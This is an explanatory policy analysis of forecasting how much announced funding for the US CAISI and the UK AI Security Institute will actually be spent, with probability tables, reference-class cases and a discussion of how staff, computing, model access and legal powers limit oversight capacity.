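Finding the stage usually means reading the legal text, because news reports are often unclear about it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the June draft would "appropriate" $100 million a year for CAISI. The draft says the sums are "authorized to be appropriated", which means Congress would have to vote at least twice before any money was available. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, uses the correct term. Another bill, reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor, would establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is also a sign that the bill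 itself provides no money.

### First example: $100 million a year for CAISI

The draft covers fiscal 2027 to 2029. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on May 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026), three weeks before the sponsors released the draft. The authorization could realistically affect funding only from 2028, which already reduces the announced $300 million to $200 million.

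The $100 million is also the maximum for CAISI's whole appropriation. Congress already provides up to $10 million of that, so the new money is $90 million a year.

Three stages remain: Congress has to pass an authorization, it has to vote the money, and CAISI has to commit it.

| Input for fiscal 2028 | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money, $ million | 90 | 90 | 90 | Draft, minus the 2026 appropriation |
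| Chance of an authorization by September 30, 2027 | 10% | 30% | 50% | Judgment |
| Share of the $90 million still in it | 11% | 60% | 100% | Low: the committee's $20 million bill. Central: judgment. High: the draft |
| Chance that Congress then votes an increase | 50% | 70% | 90% | Central: regular bills in two of the last three years. Others: judgment |
| Share of the authorized increase that it votes | 10% | 25% | 50% | Central: regional technology hubs. Others: judgment |
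| Share that CAISI commits in the first year | 75% | 80% | 95% | Low and central: NIST's AI programs and NSF. High: judgment |
| Result, $ million | 0.04 | 2.3 | 19 | |

The chance that an authorization will pass is the least certain input. Transformer gave the full draft almost no chance in this Congress, which ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the section on CAISI to a "longstanding bipartisan measure", and the House Science Committee unanimously approved its own version. A narrow bill could therefore pass even if the full draft never does.

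It could also pass without the $100 million. The committee's version authorizes $20 million, only $10 million more than CAISI gets now. That increase is the 11% in the table. In July, members of both parties introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the original draft, was pressing for a committee vote on that bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Congress may well give the government more oversight work before deciding who will pay for it.

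For the share that Congress votes, the regional technology hubs are a closer match than NSF because they were new. They got 25% of an even yearly share in 2023. NSF's 59% would be far too high, because most of it was the budget NSF already had, and none of the authorized growth arrived. As a rough check, the president's $27 million request for 2027 is $17 million above CAISI's current appropriation. That increase is 19% of the $90 million.

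The draft would let CAISI keep appropriated money "until expended", with no deadline, so it could still use any part it did not commit in the first year. But the contrast between NSF and NIH in 2026 suggests that having no deadline could also slow spending.

The central result of $2.3 million is an average and is unlikely to appear in a budget. With these inputs, the draft has a 79% chance of adding nothing in 2028 and a 21% chance of adding something, averaging $13.5 million in appropriations, of which CAISI would commit $10.8 million in the first year.

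The low and high results assume that every input is at its extreme at once. If each low value had a one-in-ten chance and the errors were independent, all five would occur together about once in 100,000 tries. A more reasonable range treats the errors as independent and lets them partly cancel out. Taking the logarithm of each input's ratio to its central value, squaring the logarithms, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a range of roughly $0.2 million to $6.5 million. This method is still too simple, because the inputs are related. For example, if Congress authorized only $20 million, it might well appropriate all of it.

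This is not a forecast of CAISI's total budget, which Congress can raise without any authorization and which the president has already asked it to raise. If we guess that CAISI has a 40% chance of getting $27 million in 2027 and a 60% chance of getting $10 million, its expected budget is about $17 million. The House committee's bill would cut NIST by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026), so under that bill CAISI would be growing while NIST as a whole shrank. Any increase that Congress would have given CAISI anyway should be subtracted from the draft's $2.3 million.

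### Second example: £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute

This figure has fewer stages left. HM Treasury calls it "additional" and describes it as money for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, so there is no money from other payers or for other purposes to subtract. The main unknown in the first formula is the number of years.

The estimate here is for outturn in 2027-28, the first full financial year after the Budget.

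| Input for 2027-28 | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money, £ million | 30 | 40 | 60 | Four, three or two years; judgment |
| Chance that the Treasury puts it in a department's budget | 75% | 90% | 98% | Judgment, after the Edinburgh computer |
| Share that is a real addition to the institute's budget | 80% | 95% | 100% | Judgment |
| Chance that Parliament votes it | 97% | 99% | 100% | Parliament's record on the Estimates |
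| Share that the institute spends in the first year | 60% | 80% | 95% | Judgment, guided by American programs |
| Result, £ million | 10 | 27 | 56 | |

Combining the errors as before gives a range of about £17 million to £43 million. This would come on top of the £60–80 million a year in the 2025 Spending Review.

The figure is 90% rather than higher, even though the chancellor included the sum in the Budget, because the £900 million for British computing was in a Budget too and most of it never reached a department. The institute, by contrast, already has staff and a budget, and its work has become more urgent. Security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models have put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

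The 80% figure for first-year spending is less reliable than it looks because no one has published what the institute actually spent. The figure comes from NIST and NSF, which have different rules and functions.

If the institute spent 80% of each year's amount at once and carried the rest over, three years of this money would produce the following pattern.

| Financial year | Planned (£ million) | Expected outturn (£ million) |
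|---|---|---|
| 2027-28 | 40 | 27 |
| 2028-29 | 40 | 34 |
| 2029-30 | 40 | 34 |
| 2030-31 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 120 | 102 |

If the Treasury took back the unspent part every year, the total would be £81 million instead of £102 million. The third year should also have a lower chance than the first two, because the government has set day-to-day budgets only up to March 2029.

### How much each input matters

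The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| **CAISI, central result $2.3 million** | | |
| Chance of an authorization | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of the $90 million in it | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Chance of an increase in the vote | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Share of the increase voted | 0.9 | 4.5 |
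| Share committed in the first year | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| **UK AISI, central result £27 million** | | |
| New money per year | 20 | 41 |
| Chance of an allocation | 23 | 29 |
| Share that is a real addition | 23 | 29 |
| Chance of a vote | 27 | 27 |
| Share spent in the first year | 20 | 32 |

The forecast for the British institute depends most on the number of years the money covers, which the Treasury could settle in one sentence. Looking for a year-by-year spending profile is therefore more useful than refining the chance of a vote in Parliament, which makes almost no difference to the forecast.

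For CAISI, the discounted figure depends most on how much Congress would authorize and how much of that it would appropriate. How quickly CAISI could commit the money hardly matters yet, but it would start to matter once Congress had appropriated the money, because the first four uncertain inputs would then be known.

### Starting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting means starting from how similar past cases turned out, then adjusting for how the new one differs. It helps because people who look only at a program's plan tend to expect it to work. Nothing in the plan for IndiaAI, for example, indicated that the first year's spending would be 3.5% of its budget.

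Eight cases are too few to estimate a cancellation rate precisely. New governments canceled large parts of two of them (25%), the chip research fund and British public computing. Even if the eight were independent random draws, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 3% to 65%.

The cases also aren't independent. The same Congress and change of president affected all the American ones, and the same change of government affected both British ones.

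The choice of reference class can change the estimate more than any later adjustment. For the £120 million, the institute's history suggests a high chance of delivery, but that is a single case. British computing announcements from the same years suggest a much lower chance. The institute's history seems the better guide, because the institute mainly needs to add to a working team, while the Edinburgh project needed a new building and a new machine.

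A forecast that borrows a payout rate from a different kind of program can also be badly wrong. NSF paid out 12% of its two-year research money in the first year. Applying that rate to an even yearly share of IndiaAI's outlay (about 2,074 crore rupees) would have given a forecast of 249 crore for 2024-25, but the mission spent 19 crore. The forecast would have been wrong because it treated a program that had not yet designed its payments like an agency that had been awarding grants for decades.

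With so little data, the cases are most useful for finding the stages where money can disappear and for ruling out very confident forecasts. Recording the starting figure and each adjustment separately lets the forecaster see which one was wrong when the result arrives.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

A usable forecast question specifies the funding stage, the document that will settle the answer and the date. "Will CAISI get $100 million?" is ambiguous because, if Congress authorized $100 million and appropriated $15 million, people could reasonably answer yes or no.

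| Question | Stage | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Will Congress enact a law by September 30, 2027 that authorizes at least $100 million for CAISI for fiscal 2028? | Authorization | Text of the law |
| Will Congress specify at least $20 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027 in a law enacted by March 31, 2027? | Appropriation | The law or its final explanatory statement |
| Did the UK AI Security Institute spend at least £80 million in 2027-28? | Outturn | Official accounts or a written answer to Parliament by December 31, 2028 |

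The second question needs to specify the final explanatory statement because earlier versions are easy to confuse with it. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) is a committee print, a draft for the members and their staff. The 2026 amount for CAISI was only an "up to" figure, so whoever writes the question should decide in advance whether "up to" $20 million counts. They should also decide what happens if Congress funds the agencies for the whole year through a continuing resolution that doesn't mention CAISI.

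Governments also rename and move these institutes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, the House committee's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the British institute has moved to another department. Each question should therefore include any successor that takes over most of the work.

The third question may have no answer, because the British government has never published a spending figure for the institute. One solution is to declare the question void if no document appears by the deadline. Counting a missing document as a no would be wrong, because it would confuse the government's spending with its record-keeping. This could get easier in the United States, where the draft would require CAISI's director to report the center's budget to two congressional committees every year, within 90 days of the president's budget.

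An average such as $2.3 million isn't enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For the first question, the forecaster multiplies the chance of an authorization (30%) by the chance that it would contain the full $100 million. If that second chance is one in three, the answer is 10%. A one-in-three chance is consistent with the 60% average in the CAISI example if the smaller authorizations averaged about $46 million.

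### From money to oversight capacity

Suppose an institute has enough money to evaluate 12 models a year, enough staff for eight and enough computing for 20, but companies give it early access to only five, so it can evaluate only five before release. Doubling its budget would not raise that number unless the money bought more access. A funding forecast is therefore useful for judging oversight only if money is what most limits the institute's work.

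For CAISI, staff could easily be scarcer than money. IFP's estimate implies a cost of roughly $454,000 per employee, so $27 million would support about 59 people. If CAISI could recruit only 40, nearly $9 million would go to something else or stay unspent.

IFP argues that CAISI's scientists and engineers need at least the top grade of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and that team leaders need more than the scale allows. Special hiring authorities allow higher pay, but only for a limited number of people. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed in June to remove the cap on "critical technical experts" from the committee's bill, then withdrew the amendment, saying that the right number was not yet clear. If CAISI's budget rises but the cap stays, it could have money for experts it isn't allowed to hire.

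A budget can also understate the staff available to an agency. IFP points out that other agencies can lend employees to CAISI without reimbursement, and that the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security could help build tests that need expertise in nuclear or biological weapons. Their staff would add to CAISI's capacity without appearing in its accounts.

Computing is easier to buy than experts, provided the institute can get it when a new model arrives. But an evaluation also involves reading the model's output, which extra processors don't speed up much. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or whether the test question was faulty.

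Lack of access to models can limit even a large agency. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power grids, banks and other critical systems, still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. The agency needed Anthropic or the White House to arrange access, and a larger appropriation alone would not have secured it.

Legal powers can add oversight capacity at little public cost. Under the June draft, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. Large developers would also have to hire licensed auditors and give them enough access to company materials. Developers that broke the reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The companies would pay for most of the auditing, so federal accounts would show only a small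 part of the oversight.

Under the same draft, if a company gave CAISI information for the center's general testing and standards work, no government could use it to regulate the activity in question, and CAISI could not publish it without the company's consent. Even a well-funded CAISI might then learn of a serious weakness and have to rely on the company to fix it.

Outsiders can observe several of these limits well before a government publishes its accounts.

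| Possible limit | Early evidence | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Staff lists, answers to lawmakers, departures of senior people | During the year |
| Pay | Salary ranges in job advertisements | When hiring starts |
| Computing | Contract notices, time allocated on public machines | Often before the computing is available |
| Access to models | Testing agreements, developers' reports on new models | Around each release |
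| Legal powers | Bills, laws and draft regulations | On publication |

If Congress passed the draft, for instance, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the center and then three months to appoint a director. The director would have 180 days from the law's enactment to set up a system for incident reports. Long before the center had a full year of accounts, anyone could check whether these deadlines had been met.

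These signs can also mislead. The administration has taken CAISI's testing agreements offline and stopped it from publishing assessments, so the lack of public documents is little evidence of how many models CAISI tested in 2026. Staff numbers are harder to hide, but a hundred people without access to new models would be more a research group than an oversight body.

### Four objections

A flat discount underestimates what honest governments will spend. Suppose two governments each intend to spend £50 million, but one announces £50 million and the other announces £100 million by including private pledges. An analyst who halves both figures gets £25 million for the first and £50 million for the second, which rewards the exaggeration. This is why other payers' money should be removed before any probabilities are applied. A government that publishes a yearly breakdown loses nothing in that first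 step. One that doesn't, like the British government with its £120 million, should get a wider range but not necessarily a lower central estimate. An agency with a long record of spending what it announces should get higher p and s values than a new one.

Low spending can also be a sign of thrift, as when IndiaAI paid only for computing that people used. It could also mean that work is finished. IFP expects CAISI to need more engineers at first, to build its tests, and fewer for that work later. Forecasting what a program will deliver, as well as what it will spend, makes it possible to tell thrift from failure. IndiaAI's chips in use reached about three quarters of the original target, which supports the thrift explanation for computing. Its fellowships reached about 5% of their target, a shortfall that thrift doesn't explain.

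Announcements can also change behavior before any money is paid out. Researchers apply for jobs and universities prepare buildings. Britain's Treasury presented the offer of up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic as a "vote of confidence" in the country's leadership, though the companies may have had their own reasons. The formula leaves out these changes in behavior, so a forecaster who wants to include them needs a separate estimate based on something observable, such as applications or signed agreements. They can also be costly, as when Commerce canceled its agreement with Natcast after the nonprofit had hired people and taken on leases.

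Budgets sometimes exceed what a government announced. France committed 125% of the money it had planned for AI research in its first strategy, and each new British government has promised its institute more. So s can be above 100%. If the British institute got a quarter more than the planned £40 million in 2027-28, the central estimate would rise from £27 million to £34 million. A serious AI incident could raise either institute's budget by more than that. IFP already wants the president's 2028 request for CAISI to be about $84 million. The formula starts from an announcement, so it can't include money that no one has proposed yet. A forecast of an institute's total budget should therefore allow for somewhat more than the highest figure proposed so far.
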